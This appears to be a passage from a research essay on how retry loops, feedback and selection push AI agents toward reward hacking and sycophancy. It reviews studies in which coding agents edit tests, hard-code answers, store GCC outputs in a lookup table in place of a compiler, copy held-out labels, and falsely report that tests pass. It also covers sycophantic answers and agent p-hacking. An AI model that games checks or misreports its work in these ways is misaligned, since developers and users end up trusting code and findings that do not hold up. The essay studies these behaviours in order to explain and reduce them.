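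A loop could use the same idea by reporting results on visible tests and using hidden tests only to confirm those results. The protection would weaken if many loops ran against the same hidden tests and shared what they learned. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden labels the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds.

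Overfitting can be much less of a problem in real competitions than in the attack. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a photo-rating contest and found that the original leaderboard showed little overfitting and that the Ladder produced almost the same ranking. They suggest that people who use a leaderboard only to see whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are already doing what the Ladder does. A coding loop that passes on every error message doesn't limit feedback in this way, and it can't simply adopt either method, because the details they withhold are often the ones a model needs to find a bug.

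### Harder tasks and longer memories

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, built ways to cheat into a set of text-based games, such as a file containing the answer, and had a program record when a model used them. In three puzzles with five difficulty levels each, most models cheated more often as the puzzles got harder. Selection would be expected to produce this pattern as honest success becomes rare, but these models also saw the result of each move, so feedback or their own judgement could also explain it.

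In another experiment, models played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, with all the earlier games kept in memory. Two of the five models never cheated here. The other three often played several games before first using the answer file, then almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues call this "addictive", but a plainer explanation is that the file's location stays in memory once a model has found it. The experiment had only 20 runs per model and no comparison without memory.

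How often a model cheats in one way poorly predicts how often it cheats in another. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden answer file but exploited planted bugs in 28% of runs. The benchmark counts any reading of the answer file as cheating, so in some cases the model may have been looking around without using what it found.

Models also game tasks when nobody has deliberately given them an opportunity. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, gave 17 models ordinary instructions for 38 research tasks. The models gamed 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks, where they controlled much of the evidence for their own results, but only 2.9% of attempts at narrow programming tasks called kernels. Each attempt was one long session in which the model could run the scorer, read the result and try again.

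In 51 sessions where Huang and colleagues could tell when the gaming started, it typically began about 71% of the way through. This is consistent with agents gaming the evaluation after honest work falls short, but they could also start late because they only reach the evaluation near the end. In a separate experiment, agents told to evade review did so more often after detailed feedback than after a bare rejection, though the design does not isolate the effect of the explanations.

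## Coding agents that run until the tests pass

Coding agents combine retries, feedback and selection. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing files and running commands. It can run the tests, read the errors and revise its code many times before it tries to stop. A loop around the agent then determines whether it can stop.

### Who decides that the work is finished

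*Loop engineering* (2026), a guide from Anthropic's team for the coding agent Claude Code, defines a loop as an agent repeating cycles of work until it meets a stop condition. In the simplest kind, the agent stops when it judges the task complete. The user then checks the result and writes the next prompt.

Claude Code's `/goal` command gives that judgement to a second model. The user types a condition, such as all the tests in one folder passing. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model each time the agent ends a turn. That model answers "met", "not yet met" or "impossible", with a short reason. If the answer is "not yet met", the agent starts another turn with the reason as guidance. Otherwise, the loop ends.

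The evaluator's only input is the conversation. It doesn't run commands or open files, so the agent has to run the tests and show the output. Anthropic therefore advises users to name the evidence they want, such as a particular command finishing without an error. Users can also add constraints ("no other test file is modified") and a limit on turns, but the evaluator judges these from the conversation too.

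Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar feature. OpenAI's *Prompting* describes the goal text as both the starting prompt and the criterion Codex itself uses to decide whether the task is complete. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* recommends goals for work in which each step depends on what the agent has just learned, such as reproducing an intermittent test failure.

A script can replace the evaluator. Claude Code lets users attach scripts, called hooks, to fixed points in its work, for example to format a file after each edit, as Anthropic describes. A Stop hook runs whenever the agent finishes a turn, and it can refuse to let the agent stop:

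```
when the agent tries to stop:
    run the tests
    if they all pass, or the script has already refused ten times:
        let the agent stop
    otherwise:
        show the agent the errors and start another turn
```

This script runs the tests itself, so the agent can't end the loop by wrongly claiming that they pass. But the agent can still change the tests to make them pass, unless the script restores the originals before running them.

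The plainest version needs no special features at all:

```
until run_tests; do
    run_agent "Make the failing tests pass."
done
```

Each pass through this shell loop starts a new session. The agent doesn't remember the previous session, but it finds the files that session left behind. The attempts are therefore not independent, because a half-finished program or a misleading comment from one session can influence all the later ones.

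Developers also nest these loops. Anthropic gives an example of a setup that checks for new bug reports every hour and works until it has dealt with each one. For each bug, agents explore three solutions in parallel and a judge reviews them. If the judge picks one of the three, the setup is running best-of-3 selection inside a goal loop, which a timer starts every hour.

All these designs rely mainly on tests to judge the code, and tests that the agent wrote itself can be weak evidence that the code works. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests.

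### One run from failing test to accepted change

Suppose a date library contains a leap-year function that checks only for divisibility by 4. The three tests from the earlier example are in a file called `test_leap`, and the one for 1900 fails. The developer sets the goal "all tests in test_leap pass".

1. The agent runs the tests and reads the message "is_leap(1900) returned True, expected False".
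2. It edits the code, reports that it has fixed the bug and ends its turn without running the tests again.
3. The evaluator finds no passing test run in the conversation. It answers "not yet met" and gives that as the reason.
4. The agent starts another turn and runs the tests. All three pass.
5. The evaluator answers "met", and the developer accepts the change.

A Stop hook would have run the tests after step 2 and saved a turn. Neither design distinguishes between the edits that the agent could have made in step 2:

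| Edit | Tests passed | Years wrong, 2001–2400 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the full rule for century years | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Reject every year divisible by 100 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Reject 1900 only | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Change the test to expect True for 1900 | 3 of 3 | 3 |

The evaluator might notice the last edit in the conversation, but the developer's condition doesn't forbid it. If the agent had tried several edits and tested each one before ending its turn, the loop would have counted them as one attempt. A log of turns can therefore understate how much the agent searched.

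### How much the visible tests leave out

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a passing test suite can overstate a program's quality. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a common data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent gets a written specification, starter code and visible tests that each check one feature. Held-out tests then check combinations of the same features. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test may need all three in one query.

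The reference solutions pass both the visible and the held-out tests, and the held-out tests add no requirements beyond the specification. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests. Most agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely. With Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 points.

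The study's headline result is that the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The detailed analysis puts the increase at 27 points, measured at the 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks with solutions over 25,000 lines. Code size predicts the gap only roughly, with an $R^2$ of 0.21.

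Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of possible interactions between features, which rises much faster than the number of features. Thinner testing of the larger programs may also explain part of it. The short tasks average 53 visible tests and the long tasks 54, although the reference solutions for the long tasks are about nine times as large. That is roughly one visible test per 100 lines of reference code on the short tasks and one per 800 on the long ones.

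Most of the failures look like unfinished engineering. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that a join had added. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking but say it wasn't deliberate. By their classification, deliberate exploits were rare.

The best-known exploit came from a run in which Codex had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Codex ran inside AIDE, a search program that keeps a tree of candidate programs and prompts the agent to extend the most promising one. At one point the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. For another candidate, the agent had run the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line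 table. This candidate looked up each program in the table instead of compiling it, and produced code that printed the stored output. AIDE selected this candidate, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Both the model and the loop contributed to that result. Random edits would not have produced the table, so the idea came from the model. But the model had also written a real compiler, and AIDE passed over it because it scored 53 and the table scored 97.

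Giving the agents more visible tests had mixed effects. Adding tests of feature combinations cut the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler task rose by 25 points.

Zhao and colleagues also tracked the gap at each step as the same agents kept searching. It never disappeared, and in several settings it grew, especially among the worst runs. In an earlier version of the study, included as an appendix, three models spent 100 steps trying to speed up small programs for graphics chips. Their feedback was how fast each program ran by itself, while the researchers measured whether it sped up the training of a complete AI model. Apparent success exceeded real success by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

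This is good evidence that longer searches produce more false progress, but weaker evidence of gaming, because a real speed-up in a small component can make no measurable difference to the total running time.

### A compiler that passed its test suite

In 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work in parallel on a C compiler. Zhao and colleagues describe it as 186,000 lines of code, written by Claude Opus 4.6 under human supervision. The agents tested the compiler against GCC's "torture" suite, more than 900 C programs that compiler developers use to find bugs, and the finished version passed the whole suite.

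On the SpecBench compiler task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. In nearly all the failures, the compiler accepted an invalid program, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The torture suite checks that correct programs run correctly but not that incorrect ones produce errors, so nothing in the loop had discouraged this.

The 14.5-point gap probably makes the compiler look better than it is. Of the 299 held-out tests, 150 came from the torture suite, which the agents had worked against. Only 61 tests used invalid programs. Since the compiler failed about 50 tests in total, it must have accepted most of the invalid programs.

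The compiler also translated some valid programs incorrectly. Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, reports 34 serious bugs of this kind. Regehr, a computer scientist who builds tools for programmers, thinks these bugs would not have survived if the loop had included Csmith and YARPGen, two existing programs that generate test cases for compilers. The compiler also had an elaborate set of optimization steps that seemed to make very little difference to the quality of its output. Regehr guesses that the agents would have done better if the loop had counted how many instructions the compiled programs executed.

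Regehr advises developers to remove as many "degrees of freedom" as they can, by which he means aspects of software that matter but have no automatic check. He asked Codex to write routines that a compiler uses to work out what values a variable can have. One tool checked that the routines were never wrong, and another measured how precise they were. A useless routine can pass either check alone. For instance, one that never rules out any value is never wrong. But it's hard to pass both checks without doing the job. Regehr considered the results better than anything he had seen in a real compiler, though he gives no figures. He had set no limit on code size, and some of the routines were large.

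Selection doesn't improve qualities that have no effect on passing, which is enough to explain the weak optimizations without gaming. Regehr has also seen gaming, including agents that left out inconvenient benchmarks and hard-coded specific test cases.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took 349 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, and 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and changed the tests to contradict the task descriptions. The "one-off" version has one wrong expected result. The "conflicting" version adds a test that requires a different result for the same input. Agents had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a flawed test, so they could pass only by violating their instructions.

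On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, *ImpossibleBench* gives these rates:

| Model | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that compared as equal to any text. In another, o3 wrote objects that were unequal until the test compared their order, and equal afterwards.

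Zhong and colleagues then varied the loop and the instructions:

| Change | Tasks and models | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| From one submission to several, with feedback | Conflicting SWE-bench, average of all models | 33% → 38% |
| From loose to strict instructions | Conflicting LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 | 92% → 1% |
| From loose to strict instructions | Conflicting SWE-bench, GPT-5 | 66% → 54% |
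| Option to stop and ask for a person | Conflicting SWE-bench, GPT-5 | 54% → 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | Conflicting SWE-bench, o3 | 49% → 12% |

The option to stop made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced the rate to almost zero, but the agents did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored that performance and prevented edits, though agents could still write special cases for the tests.

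Allowing ten submissions instead of one raised the share of tasks passed only from 33% to 38%. If every submission had an independent 33% chance of passing, ten submissions would pass 98% of the tasks. The small increase suggests that an agent usually either gamed a task by its first submission or didn't game it at all. However, the agents could run commands, including the tests, before submitting anything. The first submission may already have followed many failures, so 33% is not the rate for a model writing code without feedback.

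Zhong and colleagues also found more gaming on tasks whose original versions were easier. They suggest that cheating on a complicated task can require a good understanding of the code. When a model retries until the tests pass, gaming should make up a larger share of accepted solutions on harder tasks, but only if the model's ability to game the tests stays the same while honest success gets rarer.

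### Gaming when an honest solution exists

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested coding agents on 154 difficult contest problems, nearly all solvable. Each agent had ten minutes and could read, edit and run the files that contained the tests. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded answers in 0.7% of cases and Claude Code with Sonnet 4 in 2.1%. Google's Gemini CLI never hard-coded answers, but it altered the test script once.

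On another 20.7% of these problems, Claude Code produced what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions. One such program computed the correct answer for small inputs and printed 0 for all large ones. The researchers count heuristic solutions as misaligned behaviour rather than reward hacking, because they might be the agent's best effort at a problem it couldn't solve.

The other nine problems had faulty tests, most of which rejected valid answers. The agents hard-coded answers to four, three and two of these problems respectively. Nine problems are too few to give a reliable rate, but an increase is expected when honest solutions stop passing. Gabor and colleagues also point out that correcting a wrong test can be reasonable when nobody has told the agent not to change it.

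Some of the hard-coded programs failed even the visible tests. A loop that selected only passing programs would have rejected them, so selection can't explain why the agent wrote them.

Held-out tests detected gaming imperfectly. Of the 14 programs that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, seven were reward hacking, three were heuristic solutions and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Some heuristic solutions passed every test. Language models that read the code were better at telling the three kinds apart, at least for short contest programs.

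How often a single model games its runs can also depend heavily on the tasks. Gabor and colleagues cite figures from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. In METR's tests, o3 gamed 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but only 0.7% on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. GPT-5 gamed 18 of 789 runs across the two sets.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, published by the software company Cursor, measures a different kind of cheating, using Cursor's own data. SWE-bench Pro uses bugs that developers have already fixed in public projects, so an agent can sometimes find the fix online or in the project's history. Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, and it concluded that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell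 from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

A copied fix may be good code that a developer with the same bug would probably be glad to have, but it spoils the benchmark's measurement of how well a model can solve problems unaided. Jain also mentions in a footnote that attempts to cheat increased when the prompt included an instruction to keep working without stopping, which is roughly the instruction an agent gets in a goal loop. The post gives no figures for this increase.

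### Working tests and an unused library

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, compared the same coding agents with and without access to the tests used to score them. GitHub's Copilot agent, run with two models, had to rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework, as a library of components that other programs could reuse. The researchers scored every run on 222 tests that operated the table in a web browser. Agents with access could run these tests and see the names of the ones that failed, but not the tests' code.

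The tests required a demonstration page that displayed the table. An agent could build that page with the library, as intended, or put the working code directly in the page.

| | Without the tests (3 runs each) | With the tests (6 runs each) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, tests passed | 165 to 189 | 222 in every run |
| Claude Opus 4.7, runs that bypassed part of the library | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5, tests passed | 148 to 173 | 221 or 222 in five runs, 161 in one |
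| GPT-5.5, runs that bypassed part of the library | 0 | 5 |

The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 never used the tests, and it produced a real library. Another GPT-5.5 run put all its code in a single file of 1,758 lines and produced no library, though the agent's closing message described one.

Ma and colleagues disabled parts of a library and reran the tests to confirm that those parts were unused. In one GPT-5.5 run, the page still passed all 29 column-resizing tests. In a Claude run that did use its library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail.

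The zeros in the table are partly automatic, because agents without the tests built no demonstration page and so had nowhere outside the library to put the code. But those agents wrote real, though incomplete, libraries, whereas in three of the runs with the tests at least one part of the library had no working code.

Half of the runs with access also had a prompt that described the tests as a development aid, not the goal. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in both of the runs where it had that prompt and used the tests. Claude bypassed it only under the other, looser prompt. With so few runs, the difference between the models could be due to chance.

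Ma and colleagues argue that this isn't reward hacking, because the tests were fair and a correct library would pass them all. The behavior does fit the broader definition of specification gaming, since the agents passed the tests without delivering what the task asked for. The tests could detect whether the table worked but not where its code was.

### Retries, feedback and learned habits

Only two of these studies varied the number of attempts while keeping the model the same, and neither isolated the effect of retrying.

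| Study | What changed for a given model | Effect of more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Number of search steps | Mixed with feedback and selection |
| Zhong and colleagues | One submission or several | Mixed with feedback |
| Ma and colleagues | Access to the tests | Not measured |
| Jain | Access to history and the internet | Not measured |
| Gabor and colleagues | For some models, the software around them | Not measured |

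Selection contributed most clearly when AIDE chose the lookup table over a real compiler. GenProg's random edits had shown the same effect years earlier. The experiments by McKee-Reid and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the role of feedback, since gaming was more common after feedback than in fresh attempts. The comparison by Ma and colleagues also suggests that feedback plays a role. Agents that could run the tests wrote code to pass them, and one agent ran the suite 114 times.

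Training also matters, since different models in the same loop behaved very differently. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning after the initial training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Instructions can still change a learned habit. Strict ones cut GPT-5's gaming of contradictory contest problems from 92% to 1%.

A cleaner experiment would compare fresh sessions that start from the original files with a chain of sessions that each see the previous errors, using the same model and the same number of attempts. Single outputs would show how often the model games the tests when it has only one attempt. Repeating the experiment with a model trained to be myopic would show how much the gaming depends on training.

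Whether a myopic model would do better in these loops depends largely on the length of its episode. If the episode is a whole coding session, a model that cares only about that session still has reason to edit a test or memorize the answers, because none of the behaviour described above requires caring what happens after the tests pass. If the episode is a single edit, training gives the model no reason to prepare a trick several steps ahead, such as building the lookup table, which involved running the test programs through GCC and storing the results. But the model could still have reason to add `year != 1900`, which takes only one step.

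Even a consequence-blind model could still write database features that don't work together or a compiler that accepts invalid programs, and the loop would stop once the visible tests passed. If the tests contradicted each other, the loop could only return a program that games them or run until it reached its limit.

A loop that relies on the conversation also selects for convincing reports. Suppose that on each turn a model has a 0.5% chance of fixing a difficult bug and a 1% chance of convincing the evaluator that the tests pass when they don't. If the turns are independent, two thirds of the accepted runs will end with a false report, even though the model makes such a report on only 1% of its turns. A Stop hook that ran the tests would reject all of these false reports.

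## Users who regenerate until they are satisfied

A person who presses "regenerate" until an answer pleases them is checking the model's output, and like a test suite, they can wrongly accept or reject an answer. Their errors tend to favour what they already believe, whereas a test suite misses whatever its author forgot to test.

Suppose a tenant wrongly believes that a lease lets them leave early without paying a fee, and asks a model about it. A lawyer asks the same question. The lawyer can compare each answer with the lease, but the tenant judges mostly by how the answer sounds. With invented but plausible rates, regenerating has these effects:

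| Type of answer | Single answers | Lawyer accepts | Lawyer ends up with | Tenant accepts | Tenant ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 50% | 90% | 64% | 20% | 42% |
| Correct, with doubts | 30% | 80% | 34% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Wrong and confident, agrees with the tenant | 10% | 5% | 1% | 80% | 33% |
| Wrong, with doubts | 10% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 12.5% |

The lawyer almost always ends up with a correct answer. The tenant does so only 54% of the time, although 80% of the model's answers are correct. In the formula for retry loops, the tenant's $T/F$ is about 0.3, so regenerating gives the tenant worse results than keeping the first answer. Answers that express doubt make up 40% of single answers but only 25% of the ones the tenant keeps.

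The more often a model gives sycophantic answers, ones that tell people what they want to hear, the more often a user who regenerates will end up with one. Willison (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic, whose automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. If single answers were sycophantic at the same rates, and a user were four times as likely to accept a sycophantic answer as any other, regenerating until satisfied would raise the shares among accepted answers to 28%, 57% and 71%. The factor of four is a guess, and some of the conversations may already have included pressure from the user.

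Many users ask again in words instead of pressing the regenerate button. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a 2025 paper, gives examples from real chats, including one in which a user repeats a request and adds only the word "Best". Repeating a request this way is close to drawing a fresh sample, but objecting to the answer changes what the model is likely to write next. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. That model is now very old, but the tenant would have reached the wrong answer faster by complaining to it than by regenerating.

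### Selecting answers by human preference

Sharma and colleagues also ran an early test of whether selecting answers by human preference favours sycophancy. They drew up to 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and kept the one that scored highest on Claude 2's preference model, a reward model that Anthropic had trained partly on people's choices between answers.

Selection made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. It reduced sycophancy further when Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the preference model's input. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise a text because the user liked it.

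People's choices in the training data help explain why selection had no simple effect. In 15,000 comparisons, matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. If 10% of answers match a user's mistaken belief, and those answers win 56% of comparisons with other answers, keeping the preferred answer from each pair raises their share only to about 11%. People also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal.

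The preference model did worse on hard cases. Sharma and colleagues told a model to agree convincingly with common misconceptions, drew 4,096 answers for each, and used the preference model to select the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have reduced this to about 25%, presumably because the remaining cases had no truthful answer among the 4,096. So in about half of these cases, a truthful answer was available but the preference model did not select it.

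Crowd-workers without internet access usually preferred a truthful explanation to a persuasive falsehood, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so users who do might choose worse.

Newer work, including *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), disputes the role of preferences in training models to be sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues had already found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. Whatever the cause, a user who keeps only agreeable answers selects for agreement, provided that the model sometimes agrees when it shouldn't. Recent models still do. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* reports that GPT-5.2 behaved sycophantically on 36% of mathematics problems deliberately made contradictory.

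### Twenty analyses of noise

In statistics, the answer that pleases is often a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, so a correct test on pure noise gives a "significant" result 5% of the time. If an analyst has a model try 20 independent analyses of noise, the chance of at least one significant result is

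$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

If there is no real effect and each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one significant result is 23% with five independent analyses and 95% with 60. An analyst who keeps asking the model for new analyses until one is significant needs 20 on average and always gets a finding eventually. This can happen even when each analysis is competent and honestly reported, and the model has no preference about the result. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, which tends to lower these percentages.

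Statisticians call this p-hacking when people do it, and a coding agent can do the whole search in one session. In Kucharski's *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Claude Code looked for interesting patterns in data on 100 people. It ran all the pairwise comparisons and reported the strongest, a link between education and leisure activities with p = 0.019. Nine unrelated variables have 36 pairs, and if the tests were independent, the lowest of the 36 p-values would be 0.019 or less about half the time.

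In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) measured how often this produces false findings. They simulated trials of a job-support programme that had no effect, with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes recorded at two dates. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged them to explore. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of trials, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

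The first figure is about what an analyst would get by reporting the best of 15 independent tests. If the 18 outcomes were independent, testing each once would give at most about 60%, so the other two agents must have searched further, for example through subgroups or different regression models. The prompt also asked the agents to discuss the exploratory nature of their finding.

Their correction uses the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of its first run. They rerun it on random subsamples of the data and count how often it chooses the same analysis. The selection multiplier is

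$$\lambda=\frac{P(\text{same analysis, when its p-value is as low as first reported})}{P(\text{same analysis})}$$

and the corrected p-value is $\lambda$ times the original. For GPT-6-Luna the median multiplier was 19, which turns a p-value of 0.01 into 0.19. After correction, the rate of false findings fell from 98% to 5.1%. The price was 640 reruns per analysis and some real effects missed. In a test with 240 reruns, the corrected method detected a real effect in 49.5% of trials, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance.

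The correction doesn't cover a user who reads the result and asks for another. Gunsilius and colleagues call this a further layer of selection but leave it out of their study because nobody can reset the user.

A user's beliefs can also influence the search even if the user never regenerates. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave Claude agents opposing beliefs about questions such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. All the agents had the same data and were told to analyse it rigorously. Each ran ten rounds of ten analyses, seeing all its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 to report.

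The two sides' estimates were almost the same in the first round and moved apart over the next nine. The final choice widened the gap further. Feedback and selection therefore both contributed, and the researchers could separate their effects because they had logs of every round. A smaller gap remained on the immigration question even after they scrambled the data to remove any real connection.

Asking openly for a favourable result doesn't always change the numbers much. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), agents were told to choose, among defensible analyses, the result closest to the hypothesis. The share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex, both within the margin of error. But Claude Code's written verdict reversed, so a user who reads only the verdict would be selecting for wording.

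Researchers who use language models to label texts before a statistical test can also search over prompts and models. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that a deliberate choice of model and prompt could make almost anything look significant. A paper that reports the chosen set-up leaves out the rejected prompts. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that the set-up may even look reproducible, because anyone who reruns it may get similar results.

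### Pressing for a higher score

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who tracks a single score and keeps asking for a higher one. Agents had to improve machine-learning programs on 34 tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction competitions. Each agent could see a public evaluation file that included the correct labels, but not a second, private evaluation set. After each round, for up to 30 rounds, a simulated user message reported the latest public score and asked for a better one.

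Gaming here meant using the public labels as a shortcut, mostly by copying them into the predictions or training on them. It occurred in 403 of 1,326 runs (30%) and on every task. The paper's conclusion gives 462 runs, but the rates it reports for each model family fit 403. GPT models gamed 61.0% of their runs and Claude models 27.3%, while DeepSeek R1 and three Llama models rarely did. Chen and colleagues reported rates of 97.1% for GPT-5.4 and 64.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. A language model identified the gaming. People who checked a sample found that it had missed 15 cases and wrongly flagged two.

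Models that did better on the private data also tended to game more, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. This fits the earlier finding that cheating on a complicated task can require a good understanding of it. However, 13 models from four families are not enough to separate the effect of ability from that of differences in training.

To test the effect of pressure, Chen and colleagues changed the tone of the messages for four agents on three tasks, which gives 12 runs per row:

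| Pressure | Typical message | Runs gamed by round 5 | Average first gamed round | Private performance (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | "Please try another clean improvement." | 3 of 12 | 19.7 | 0.92 |
| Medium | "Better, but keep going." | 7 of 12 | 8.2 | 0.44 |
| High | "This still is not enough!!!" | 9 of 12 | 4.1 | 0.33 |
| Hostile | Insults and swearing | 5 of 12 | 12.2 | 0.31 |

Gaming came earlier as pressure rose from low to high, but it came later with hostile messages than with high-pressure ones. With 12 runs per row, this reversal could be chance. Tone also isn't the only difference between the rows, because the low-pressure message asks for a "clean" improvement, which may itself discourage cheating.

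The user in these runs was never satisfied with ordinary progress. In a smaller experiment on census data, the loop ended early only at a perfect public score, which, as with contradictory tests, the model could realistically reach only by gaming. All ten runs reached 100% this way, while accuracy on the private data stayed near 81%. We can't tell from this design how much the repeated requests contributed, because there was no comparison with the same number of fresh attempts. Copying the labels, like hard-coding, takes only one step, so a myopic model could still do it.

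### When a change of standard helps

A fixed test accepts `return year == 2024` every time, but a programmer who reads the line will probably reject it and add a test for 2028. On the hard task described earlier, a third of the solutions that passed the tests gamed them. If a person read each passing solution and caught nine in ten of those that gamed the tests, only about 5% of the solutions they accepted would be gaming, and they would read fewer than two solutions per task on average. If honest solutions were a hundred times rarer, 83% of the solutions the same person accepted would game the tests in ways they fail to recognize.

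People can also change what they ask for. Chen and colleagues added a sentence forbidding the use of the public labels for training, tuning or prediction, and gaming fell from all 12 runs to one. With a softer reminder that the labels were a held-out test set, gaming still occurred in nine runs. In one of those, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to train on the labels and then copied them into its predictions. Unlike the messages demanding a bigger jump in the score, the explicit sentence stated part of the goal that the score left out, which is why it helped.

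Changing the standard, like raising the threshold, helps only if it rejects a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. That is likely when the user has learned something about the task, such as a missing requirement, and would also apply the new standard to an answer they liked. If an analyst sees no effect on employment and then decides that earnings were the real question, the analyst is choosing a standard to fit noise in the data.

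Analysts can tighten the standard with each attempt. If they count attempt $k$ as significant only when its p-value is below $0.05/2^k$, the chance of ever accepting a false finding stays below 5% however many attempts they make, as long as they don't choose the analyses by looking at the data. The second attempt then needs a p-value below 0.0125 and the tenth below 0.00005, and few users who are tired of regenerating raise their standards that quickly.

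Someone who sees only the final answer can't make this adjustment. Miao and colleagues had reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields judge 40 of the agents' analyses, with three reviewers for each. At least two of the three found no major error in 31 of the analyses, including some from both sides of each question. The reviewers often disagreed with one another, and they may well have been right about most of the analyses, but each summary they read described only one analysis out of 100.

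A user who regenerates answers also sees the rejected ones, which are evidence too. In the lease example, 88% of the answers the tenant rejects are correct. A script would discard them, but the tenant could notice that many of them mention the same fee and reread the lease.

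## Delayed outcomes and training on accepted outputs

Someone who regenerates an answer usually judges it within seconds, but in other loops the judgment comes much later. For example, a shop can post each of a model's product descriptions for a month and keep one that sells well. The model's own objective may not include anything that happens after it finishes writing, but the loop still selects its text for its effect on sales over the following month.

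Suppose the shop sells headphones, and 2% of the model's descriptions overstate the battery life. The shop posts one description a month and stops when sales reach a target. An accurate description reaches the target 5% of the time, and one that overstates the battery life reaches it 40% of the time. The loop takes about 17.5 months on average, and 14% of the descriptions it keeps overstate the battery life.

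The arithmetic is the same as for a one-second check, but the delay limits how much selection the shop can do. Keeping the best of twelve monthly descriptions gives about 2.3 bits of selection a year. Showing 1,000 descriptions to different groups of customers at the same time gives about 8.5 bits in a month. Testing them together also makes the comparison fairer, since a description posted alone in December may pass only because of Christmas.

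A longer delay can also improve the check. If the shop waits three months and subtracts returned headphones from sales, the overstated descriptions may lose their advantage.

### What rejected attempts leave behind

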